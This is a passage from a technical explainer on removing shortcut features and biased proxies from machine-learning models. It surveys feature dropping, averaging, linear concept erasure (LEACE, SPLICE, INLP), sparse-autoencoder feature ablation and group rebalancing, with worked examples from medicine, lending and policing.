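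The next step is to remove the proxies too. Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, tried this on a commercial system that directs police patrols. They deleted inputs that were both important to the model and correlated with race, retrained it, and repeated the process. Deleting inputs often made related ones much more important to the model, and some of those then had to be deleted too. Poverty, renting and household income were among the inputs deleted most often. Einarsson and colleagues, two of whom work for the vendor, report no significant change in accuracy in any of the four cities they studied.

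The patrol models had many overlapping inputs, so they could do without some of them. In criminal justice more generally, Yang and Dobbie expect that a strict rule against proxies would leave almost no usable inputs, because nearly every input correlates with race. Checking inputs one at a time can also miss a proxy formed by several inputs together. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two inputs jointly served as a proxy, and the outcome depended mainly on their product. Deleting one of them and retraining raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%. When there are several protected attributes, choosing inputs to reduce the proxy effect for one may increase it for another, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) discusses.

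### Keeping the feature in training and neutralising it afterwards

The alternative is to let the model use the shortcut feature during training and take away its influence only when making predictions. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method and illustrated it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. It has two steps:

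1. Train the model on all inputs, including the shortcut feature. The feature then absorbs its own effect, and the proxies keep only the predictive value they have among people who share the same value of the feature.
2. When predicting, ignore each person's actual value and substitute the population mean for everyone.

In a linear model, replacing the feature with its mean gives the same result as predicting once for each value of the feature and averaging the predictions. In a model with interactions or nonlinear effects, the two results can differ, and an average value such as "7% Hispanic" may be unlike anything in the training data, so averaging the predictions is safer. The weights are the same for everybody, usually each value's share of the population.

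Averaging gives the same guarantee as dropping the column: two people who differ only in the shortcut feature get the same score. The results for Yang and Dobbie's hypothetical defendants show where the methods differ:

| Treatment of race | Weight on a criminal record | Average score, white | Average score, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training and prediction | 0.541 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Dropped before training | 0.707 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
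| Used in training, then averaged over | 0.541 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Dropping race also averages its effect, but with weights that depend on the person's other inputs. The model without race in effect adds 0.330 × 40/55 = 0.24 to the score of anyone with a criminal record and 0.330 × 10/45 = 0.07 to the score of anyone without one. Pope and Sydnor's method adds 0.330 × 0.5 = 0.165 to every score. The gap of 0.27 that their method leaves between the groups' average scores comes entirely from the difference in criminal records. If biased policing produced some of those records, the record itself is an unsound basis for the prediction, and neutralising race does not fix that.

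Insurance researchers use the same distinction. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) calls the price from a model without the sensitive attribute the "unawareness price" and the averaged price the "discrimination-free price". The two are equal if the attribute adds no predictive value to the other inputs. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) counts this as a safety advantage, because the method reduces to ordinary learning if the training data contain no discrimination.

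Different ways of neutralising a feature can produce different prices. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) compares two methods in a worked example where men are the costlier group. Both charge men and women the same price if their other risk factors are the same. The discrimination-free price blends the best estimates for men and women. The paper's own alternative changes the probabilities used for pricing. Its price moves towards the men's price as a customer's other risk factors increase, and eventually exceeds it.

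Neutralising a feature requires recording it for the training data, which may be difficult or legally risky for attributes such as race. It also works best when the feature is a separate column. A developer could give the tissue model the hospital as an extra input and average over it afterwards, but the colour would still be in the image, and the model might learn to rely on either. In Khani and Liang's example with two shortcut features, dropping s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1. Keeping s₂ in training and then fixing it at its mean leaves that weight at 2/3, which is better but still gives s₁ an influence it should not have.

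### A test on mortgage decisions

Comparing these methods on real data is hard because nobody knows what the unbiased decisions would have been. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) avoids this problem by adding bias to about two million US mortgage applications from 2018. Tenev randomly changed approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials until their denial rate doubled, and left all other decisions unchanged. He then trained boosted decision trees on the altered data and checked how well each method recovered the original decisions. For each method, he set the cut-off so that the overall denial rate matched the rate in the altered data, about 7.2%.

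| | Denial rate, Hispanic or Latino | Denial rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Ethnicity dropped before training | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Ethnicity averaged over | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| More favourable of the two predictions | 13.6% | 6.7% |

Dropping ethnicity removed only 2.0 of the 9.8 percentage points that Tenev had added, while averaging removed 5.8. Some of the remainder is probably due to the cut-off, which made every model deny more people than the lenders had. Measured against the original decisions, the AUC was 0.784 for dropping and 0.785 for averaging, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have seen almost no difference between the two methods.

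The last row of the table shows Tenev's own method, which denies an application only if the model would deny it under both ethnicities. He designed it to address a weakness of averaging. Hispanic and Latino applicants made up 7.2% of the sample, so the average is close to the prediction for other applicants, even where that prediction fits Hispanic and Latino applicants poorly. In the original data, for example, lenders denied 80% of other applicants whose debt payments exceeded 80% of their income, but only 75% of such Hispanic or Latino applicants. In this experiment the added bias outweighed such differences, and the method gave 97% of Hispanic or Latino applicants the prediction they would have received as members of the other group.

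Tenev then added the same number of denials, this time by rejecting applications from the neighbourhoods with the highest proportions of Hispanic or Latino residents, so the bias worked through location and also affected other applicants who lived there. Dropping ethnicity failed again. Taking the more favourable prediction left two thirds of the added denials of Hispanic or Latino applicants in place, because changing the ethnicity on an application does not change its address. Averaging did much better, but only because Tenev averaged over county as well as ethnicity. This discarded any legitimate information the county carried and required knowing that location was part of the problem.

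The same limit would probably have applied to the pneumonia networks. Averaging over asthma would have removed the effect of a recorded asthma diagnosis on the predicted risk. But if doctors also sent patients to intensive care for wheezing, with or without a recorded diagnosis, wheezing itself would have lowered the predicted risk, and the network would still have recommended sending some of those patients home.

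## Removing the feature from the model's internal representation

In images and text, the shortcut feature is usually spread through the input, so a developer can't delete it like a column in a table. The pink or purple cast covers a whole tissue slide, and a biography can reveal a person's gender through names, pronouns and many smaller clues. But a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and in most classifiers the last layer only takes weighted sums of those numbers. A developer who can find the shortcut feature in the representation can remove it there without changing the input.

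Most methods assume that the feature corresponds to a direction in the representation. If the feature is slide color, for example, purple slides lie further along that direction than pink ones. These methods remove the feature by giving every slide the same value along that direction.

### What removal costs the core feature

Suppose that colour and tissue each have a direction of length 1, and that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. In suitable coordinates, colour is (1, 0) and tissue is (0.6, 0.8). The simplest way to remove colour, an orthogonal projection, sets the first coordinate to zero. This shortens the tissue direction to (0, 0.8), which is 0.8 of its original length. The projection weakens the tissue signal but doesn't reduce noise at right angles to the colour direction.

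An oblique projection can remove colour and leave the tissue direction unchanged. It maps each point (a, b) to (0.75b, b), so colour goes to zero and tissue stays at (0.6, 0.8). But it also maps (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25, so noise in that direction grows by a factor of 1.25. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that any linear map that removes one direction and preserves another at cosine ρ must amplify some inputs by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and about 3.6 at 0.96. At 1 or −1, the two features lie on the same line, so no linear map can remove one and preserve the other.

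### Erasing whatever correlates with the feature

Linear concept erasure finds the direction to remove from the covariance, Σ, between the representation and the feature. For a feature with two values, such as slide colour, Σ points from the average representation of the pink slides to that of the purple ones. A projection P erases the feature if PΣ = 0, which makes the two averages equal. No linear predictor of colour can then have a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss such as log-loss. This guarantee is exact on the data used to fit the projection and approximate on new data.

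Many projections meet this condition. The method in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the one that changes the representation least, measured by average squared distance:

1. Rescale the representation so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated (whitening).
2. Project orthogonally to remove the direction that covaries with the feature.
3. Undo the rescaling.

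For a two-valued feature, LEACE removes a single direction, usually out of hundreds. It needs feature labels but doesn't require retraining the network. When BERT was used to predict people's professions from their biographies, LEACE reduced a measure of the accuracy gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representation raised the gap to 0.158. One likely reason is that the gap is measured between men and women in the same profession, whereas LEACE equalises their average representations only over all professions together.

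This distinction can matter a lot, as the tissue slides show. Suppose the representation has a tissue coordinate t, which is 1 for cancer and −1 for healthy tissue, plus some noise, and a colour coordinate c, which is 1 for purple and −1 for pink. Colour and diagnosis have a correlation of 0.96, so t also covaries with colour, and the covariance of (t, c) with colour is (0.96, 1). LEACE then maps (t, c) to (t − 0.96c, 0).

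| Group | Training images | Average tissue coordinate | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, pink | 392 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Healthy, purple | 8 | −1 | −1.96 |
| Cancer, pink | 8 | 1 | 1.96 |
| Cancer, purple | 392 | 1 | 0.04 |

The pink slides now average (392 × −0.04 + 8 × 1.96) / 400 = 0, and the purple slides also average 0, so the condition holds. But the distance between the two majority groups has shrunk from 2 to 0.08. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a classifier using only the original tissue coordinate would be right 97.7% of the time. After LEACE, the best linear classifier is right on about 53% of slides in the majority groups. Recolouring a cancer slide from purple to pink also moves its score from 0.04 to 1.96, so the model still responds to colour, but in the opposite direction. A model can therefore fail a flip test even when no linear predictor can detect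 colour.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit how much removing the feature harms the task. Their method, SPLICE, also removes the covariance between the representation and the feature, but its projection must leave the representation's covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the representation least. Such a projection exists unless the two covariances point along the same line.

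For the tissue slides, SPLICE multiplies t − 0.96c by about 13. That restores the covariance with the diagnosis but enlarges the noise just as much, so the groups are no easier to separate. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, refitting a linear layer without regularisation after either one gives identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. This is because an invertible linear map connects the two projected representations, and the refitted weights compensate for it.

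The choice of projection matters if the last layer stays frozen, or if it is refit with a penalty on large weights, because the penalty limits how far the layer can scale a weak signal back up. With a penalised refit on biographies and on toxic comments in three languages, SPLICE had higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE when the feature and label were strongly correlated.

Holstege and colleagues also applied the projections to language models without refitting them, aiming to remove stereotypes about professions ("plumber" suggests a man) but keep facts (a "waitress" is a woman). In Llama 2 7B, each unit of stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, and every projection brought this below 1. Each unit of factual score originally multiplied the odds by 15.71. LEACE lowered this to 12.14, while SPLICE preserved the factual signal but raised the figure to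 24.27, more than 50% above the original. In Llama 3 8B, the factual figure fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and 13.43 with SPLICE.

### Erasing within each label

Other erasure methods can have the same problem that LEACE has with the tissue slides. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the feature and the label are correlated, any erasure of this kind either removes all linear information about the label or leaves the feature linearly detectable within at least one label. The table above shows the second outcome, since the cancer slides average 0.04 if purple and 1.96 if pink.

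He and colleagues studied privacy, but their medical example involves a known shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest tube, so classifiers of chest X-rays can learn to rely on the tube. In their 19,237 X-rays, 88% of those with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube. They also propose an alternative to LEACE that removes only the covariance between the representation and the feature within each label. For the tissue slides, this leaves a representation that depends on t alone.

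They erased the tube from a medical image model's representation and trained a linear classifier of pneumothorax on the result. The figures are AUCs:

| Cases the classifier must tell apart | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax from no pneumothorax, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax with a tube from images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
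| Pneumothorax without a tube from images with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

LEACE reversed the tube's effect, as in the tissue example, so that a tube made a pneumothorax harder for the classifier to detect. Erasing within each label avoided this reversal and halved the advantage that a tube gave. But the shortcut endangers patients with an untreated pneumothorax, and both methods made the classifier worse at detecting them. Even erasing within each label therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups of patients without helping either. This method also needs enough examples of every combination of label and feature. Its estimate for patients without a pneumothorax rested on about 100 images with tubes, and the tissue data have only eight slides in each minority group. When He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes on photographs of faces, the method had an advantage over LEACE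 only for strongly associated pairs.

All these guarantees cover only linear predictors. After LEACE, linear classifiers could barely detect the erased attribute in new face photographs (AUC 0.54 to 0.55), but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Erasure is therefore safer just before the final linear layer than at an earlier layer, where the layers that follow can recover the feature. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a variant that also uses each example's true feature value, and warns that it can increase what nonlinear predictors recover. He et al. found such an increase in medical images, where a related method made it easier for a neural network to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

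### Finding the direction with a classifier

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method, trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted feature from the model's representation, then removes the direction of that classifier's weights from the representation. It repeats this with a new classifier on what remains until linear classifiers can no longer predict the feature.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that removing a feature with a probing classifier can fail even under ideal conditions. They assume that the core feature and the unwanted feature occupy separate coordinates, and that the unwanted feature's coordinates predict it perfectly. A classifier trained to predict the unwanted feature may still put weight on the core feature. If the two features are correlated among the examples nearest the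 classifier's boundary, using both gives a wider margin, and standard training tends to produce wide margins.

Suppose the classifier for colour has weights of 0.6 on tissue (t) and 0.8 on colour (c), and a diagnostic model with no shortcut has a score of t. The projection changes that score to 0.64t − 0.48c, so the attempted repair has made a sound model depend on colour. Later rounds cannot undo this mixing, and each round usually removes more of the representation, so nothing useful is left after enough rounds.

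To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples that shared one value of the unwanted feature, so they could not learn the shortcut. A good removal method should have left these classifiers unchanged. On natural language inference, with negation as the unwanted feature, INLP reduced accuracy to chance whenever negation and the label were correlated at all. Stopping the removal early does not solve the problem. In a synthetic task of detecting number words, sentence length agreed with the label 80% of the time. When accuracy began to drop, a common signal to stop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the repair.

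They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to do its task while preventing a second classifier from predicting the feature. This reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation, and it made no significant difference on two sets of tweets where the unwanted features were the author's gender and race.

Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a model known to be free of the shortcut, and rejecting the method if the model starts to use the feature. Their results also mean that a loss of accuracy after erasure is not evidence that the model relied on the feature. The film-review classifier lost 20 points when Ravuru and Srivastava erased words such as "terrible" from its internal representation, but it had barely responded when they edited those words out of the reviews.

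Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) uses a similar projection to remove image artifacts such as watermarks. The developer collects images with and without the artifact and fits a unit vector v that separates their representations at a chosen layer. Each representation h then becomes h − (v·h)v + (v·m)v, where m is the average representation of images without the artifact. This gives a watermarked photograph the same value along v as an average unmarked one, which keeps it within the range the later layers were trained on. The method needs no retraining, but it applies the correction to every image, so any core information along v is lost for unmarked images too. A badly fitted direction can also mix features, as INLP does.

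### Switching off individual features

A single neuron often responds to both core and shortcut features, so switching off neurons can do a lot of damage. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original from them. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used one to repair image classifiers in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They ranked its features by their correlation with the shortcut in a small labelled sample, set the top 1% to zero, and passed the reconstruction to the classifier's unchanged last layer.

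They tested this on photographs of birds and of skin lesions. In the skin data, half of the benign lesions had coloured bandages beside them but only 0.5% of the malignant ones did, so the worst group was malignant lesions with bandages. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images per group. AlexNet and ResNet50 are older image networks, and ResNet50 is much deeper.

| Data and network | Original | Features off, 25 | Last-layer retraining, 25 | Features off, 200 | Last-layer retraining, 200 |
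|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

The method works best when labels are scarce and the autoencoder separates the shortcut cleanly, as it seems to have done for ResNet50 on skin lesions. There it worked almost as well (74.3%) with labels for benign lesions only. The labelled sample was also balanced, so a feature that only indicated malignancy would not have correlated with bandages. This avoids the problem LEACE has on the tissue slides.

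Accuracy stayed roughly level until more than 70% of the features were switched off. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcut and core features are well separated, but it could also mean most features contribute little. They report no comparison with switching off features at random. The test sets had only 100 images per group, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses matrix factorisation instead of an autoencoder to split the representations of CLIP, a model that links images and text, into concepts. Removing the background concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a standard shortcut dataset.

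### Deleting concepts and retraining

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a set of concepts that people can interpret, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. An expert can read the list of concepts and delete a shortcut such as "beach". Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, had six people do this for two kinds of model trained on the waterbird photographs. PIP-Net represents its 100 to 200 concepts as image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses about 10 to 30 concepts described in words.

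| Worst-group accuracy on waterbirds | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Unwanted concepts deleted | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Deleted, then retraining with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Deleting the background concepts without retraining made Post-hoc CBM worse, probably because it had few concepts and had relied so heavily on backgrounds that little remained after the deletion. Ordinary retraining used the same biased photographs, and the model learned to use other background concepts instead. "Water" became one of its main concepts for waterbirds, and "bamboo" became one for landbirds.

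CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, uses the deleted concepts to correct the training data:

1. Record how strongly each training image activates the deleted concepts.
2. Train a classifier to tell the real combinations of label and activations from combinations with shuffled labels, and use its odds to weight the images. With perfect estimates, each minority slide in the tissue data would get a weight of 25 and each majority slide about 0.51.
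3. Add unwanted concepts to images with low weights, for example by blending a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water, and keep the label.
4. Retrain on the weighted and altered images.

The expert marks perhaps a dozen concepts instead of labeling thousands of images. The gain with Post-hoc CBM varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. Weighting without the added concepts did slightly better with Post-hoc CBM (55.6%). Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model to choose which concepts to delete. On the celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy then rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

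### A silent output can hide a surviving feature

A repaired model may stop responding to a feature that its representation still contains. This matters if someone will later fine-tune the model or reuse its representation for another task. Samanta and colleagues studied the problem in small synthetic networks that compress 16 inputs into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They gave two of the inputs, A and B, opposite directions in the compressed representation, so erasing B with LEACE roughly doubled A's reconstruction error.

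They then trained the networks to stop outputting B, while keeping the encoder (the part that compresses the inputs) fixed. This left A intact, and B's output could no longer distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it (AUC 0.505). But restoring just the constant that the network adds in computing B's output to its earlier value raised the AUC to 0.815 on average over 100 networks. The output unit gives zero whenever its total is below zero, and training had pushed nearly all the totals below zero without destroying their order. Recovery was only partial, since at a false-alarm rate of about 1% the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

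Restoring the constant failed when the encoder had also been trained during suppression. In a separate set of 30 networks, it gave an AUC of 0.820 with a fixed encoder and 0.501 with a trained one. A linear classifier on the trained encoder's representation also did little better than chance, though a more flexible classifier based on decision trees reached 0.722. Adding a small amount of noise reduced that to 0.502, so the remaining signal for B was weak.

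Training the encoder only on the other 15 outputs weakened B almost as much, because B disturbed those outputs without helping to predict them. A shortcut feature, by contrast, does help to predict the label in the original data, so further training on those data would probably strengthen it again, just as ordinary retraining brought water and bamboo features into the bird classifier. Samanta and colleagues have not tested whether large image or language models behave like their synthetic networks.

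## Correcting the data and its balance

Correcting the data addresses the cause of a shortcut, so later training is less likely to bring it back. The most direct correction is to change the step that created the misleading pattern. If that isn't possible, a developer can change how much each group of examples counts in training.

### Repairs at the source

Sometimes a shortcut comes from how the data are recorded. Most patients in the pneumonia data have a blood urea nitrogen level of 0, because the records use 0 when nobody ordered this kidney test. Caruana and colleagues found that their model gave these patients a lower risk, which suggests that doctors skip the test for patients who look healthy, and that the 0 therefore reflects a doctor's opinion. A developer could replace the 0s with a normal value such as 15, but this would still mark these patients, since few measured patients have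 exactly that level. Random values from the healthy range of 10 to 20 would hide the difference better.

In other datasets the labels are wrong. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, takes its labels from software that reads radiology reports. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* cites a finding that the dataset's labels for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) agreed with radiologists only about 60% of the time. Even random errors encourage shortcuts, because they reduce the core feature's advantage. If 20% of the tissue labels were flipped at random, a perfect tissue model would match 80% of them and a colour-only model 78.8%, so the advantage would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.2.

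Pneumothorax classifiers can also use chest tubes as a shortcut. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that CheXNet, a network trained on ChestX-ray14, performed poorly on pneumothorax of every size when the patient had no tube. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tried to correct this with better labels. Annotators outlined the edge of the collapsed lung in the training images, and the network learned to locate the collapse as well as detect it. An intermediate version had outlines for 47% of its positive images. The final version had them for all of its roughly 4,000 positive images and added new images from clinical sites.

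| AUC for pneumothorax in one lung | Intermediate version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| Pneumothorax with a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Pneumothorax without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The advantage from a tube fell from 0.166 to 0.061. It was no longer significant for collapses wider than 1 cm, though a tube still made small ones easier to detect. Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines, but the new images may have mattered as much. Older networks trained on public data without outlines reached an AUC of 0.778, higher than the intermediate version's, and about 3% of the final version's training images came from the hospital that supplied the test images. Outlining is also risky because annotators may mark only the images in which the edge is clearly visible. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*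 used simple boxes for that reason.

Combining data from several hospitals can create a shortcut that none of them had alone. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The pneumonia network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. On X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data, it reached 0.815, while networks trained on just one of the two hospitals reached 0.725 and 0.756. Pooling therefore did no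 visible harm in Indiana, but it made the 0.931 score from the two training hospitals misleading.

Zech and colleagues sampled 10,000 patients from each training hospital so that 5% of each sample had pneumonia. The network's accuracy in Indiana then no longer differed significantly from its accuracy on new patients from the training hospitals. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common in one hospital as in the other, the internal score rose but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Because the samples were built to differ only in how common pneumonia was, this is good evidence that the imbalance caused the gap. The evidence that balancing fully repaired the model is weaker, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the test could have missed a sizeable gap. The images also still contained the hospital markers. Networks could even recognise the department within Mount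 Sinai, and balancing the hospitals does not correct differences between departments.

Adding more sites is therefore not enough. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) used richer COVID-19 data than earlier work, but their networks were still accurate on sources they had seen and poor on new ones. Using only similar hospitals does not solve the problem either. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a second dataset. Networks trained on that second dataset, which came from a single region, also did badly on data from elsewhere.

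### Outcomes that treatment has changed

The pneumonia records report deaths and survivals correctly, but intensive care lowered the death rate among asthmatics. Suppose, for illustration, that asthmatics have a 20% risk of dying with ordinary care and a 5% risk with intensive care, and that other patients have a 10% risk with ordinary care. The records cover 1,000 asthmatics, who all received intensive care, and 9,000 other patients, who all received ordinary care. A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics. The hospital wants to know who would be in danger with only ordinary care, so the correct prediction is 20%.

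If the developer excludes the asthmatics, the asthma input is 0 for every remaining patient, so training never adjusts the weights attached to it. The network then predicts roughly the same risk for an asthmatic as for any other patient with the same findings, about 10%, which is half the true risk.

Relabelling all the asthmatic patients as having died raises their predicted risk of death to 100%. The hospital would at least admit them, but the score would no longer distinguish a young patient with mild asthma from a frail 80-year-old with asthma. The network could also associate wheezing with death and overestimate the risk for patients who wheeze for other reasons.

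The third repair is to add the missing variable. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) suggests recording whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. Weld and Bansal expect that a retrained model would then show that asthma by itself raises the risk. In the invented example, the missing variable is intensive care. The developer includes it in training and then sets it to "ordinary care" for every patient when predicting.

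That repair also fails with these records. Suppose the model multiplies the baseline risk of 10% by one factor for asthma and another for intensive care. Asthma and intensive care always occur together in the records, so the data determine only the product of the two factors, which is 0.5. The true factors, 2 for asthma and 0.25 for intensive care, fit the data perfectly and predict a 20% risk for asthma patients under ordinary care. Factors of 1 and 0.5 fit equally well but predict 10%, and factors of 0.5 and 1 predict 5%.

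Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 asthmatics had received ordinary care and 20 of them died, along with 45 of the 900 in intensive care. Without the care variable, the model would predict a risk of 65/1,000 = 6.5% for asthmatics, but if the variable is included, the model can learn the correct risks of 20% under ordinary care and 5% in intensive care.

| Repair | Predicted risk for an asthmatic under ordinary care |
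|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Exclude asthmatics | About 10% |
| Relabel asthmatics as deaths | 100% |
| Add care, all asthmatics had intensive care | Undetermined |
| Add care, 100 asthmatics had ordinary care | 20% |

This last estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points because it rests on 100 patients. It would also be too low if doctors chose those patients for being at low risk. If doctors kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care, and 8% of those died, the model would predict 8% and still rank asthmatics as lower-risk than other patients. The developer would then have to add the information that guided the doctors, such as the severity of the asthma. Assigning care at random would avoid the problem, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical.

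Data on intensive care patients without asthma could replace the missing data on asthmatics under ordinary care only with a further assumption about how the effects of asthma and care combine. If the patients without asthma had a 2.5% risk in intensive care, a model that multiplies the two effects would predict a 20% risk for asthmatics under ordinary care, while one that adds them would predict 12.5%, even though both models fit the records perfectly.

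Treatment may have distorted the effect of age too. Weld and Bansal point out that the pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps at age 86 and drops after 100. They suspect that doctors treat very old patients less aggressively, but give them more attention again once they reach 100.

### Giving the groups equal weight

If the labels are correct but too few examples contradict the shortcut, the developer can rebalance the data. For the tissue slides, *subsampling* keeps all eight images in each minority group and eight random images from each majority group. Colour is then unrelated to the diagnosis, but only 32 of the 800 images remain. *Reweighting* keeps every image and multiplies the loss on each minority image by 392/8 = 49. Drawing each minority image 49 times as often has the same effect on average.

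With these weights, a model that uses only colour does no better than chance. But a large network can use colour for the 784 majority images and memorise the other 16. Its loss on those 16 is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 49 makes almost no difference. Memorisation is a danger with so few images. Delzer and Bender trained a network on these slides without reweighting, and it classified every training image correctly but only 9.2% of the new slides in the worst group.

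Reweighting the training examples can influence what the network learns before it fits them all. It therefore works better with early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters, both of which keep the network from memorising the exceptions to the shortcut.

### Group DRO

Equal weights are also only a guess, since some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted for large networks in 2019, adjusts the weights during training. Its aim is to minimise the average loss in whichever group has the highest one:

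1. Give every group the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the network on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight, and return to step 2.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the loss stays at 2 in the two minority groups and 0.1 in the two majority groups. After ten examples from every group, each minority group has a weight of about 0.43 and each majority group has a weight of about 0.07.

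A model that does well in its worst group does at least as well on any mixture of the groups, so Group DRO protects against a change in the mix of patients. It does so only for groups that someone has defined, and needs a group label for every training example. It also requires a network that can't fit the training data perfectly. With the usual settings, Group DRO fitted every group of the celebrity-face data almost perfectly, and its accuracy in the worst group of new faces was no better than that of ordinary training (41.1%). When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger, Group DRO reached 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%, because a network that can't fit every example lowers its average loss most by doing worse on the smallest group.

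Small groups usually have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a minority group of tissue slides and 0.05 for a majority group. Training then concentrates on the minority group until its loss is 0.30 lower than the majority group's. On the bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

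The next table gives the results after tuning each method for worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Data | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Language inference (MNLI) | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

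Weighting the groups equally comes close to Group DRO on the images, but on language inference it does worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasises the rarest group. On the bird photographs, Group DRO raises the average error from 3.0% to 6.5%.

### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that retraining the whole network is often unnecessary. In their view, the network has usually learned the core feature already, but its last layer gives too much weight to the shortcut. They trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, and it scored 38.4% in the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test photographs with plain grey, the same network scored 94%. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds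 scored 95.5%.

Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the network normally on the unbalanced data.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and subsample the other groups to the same size.
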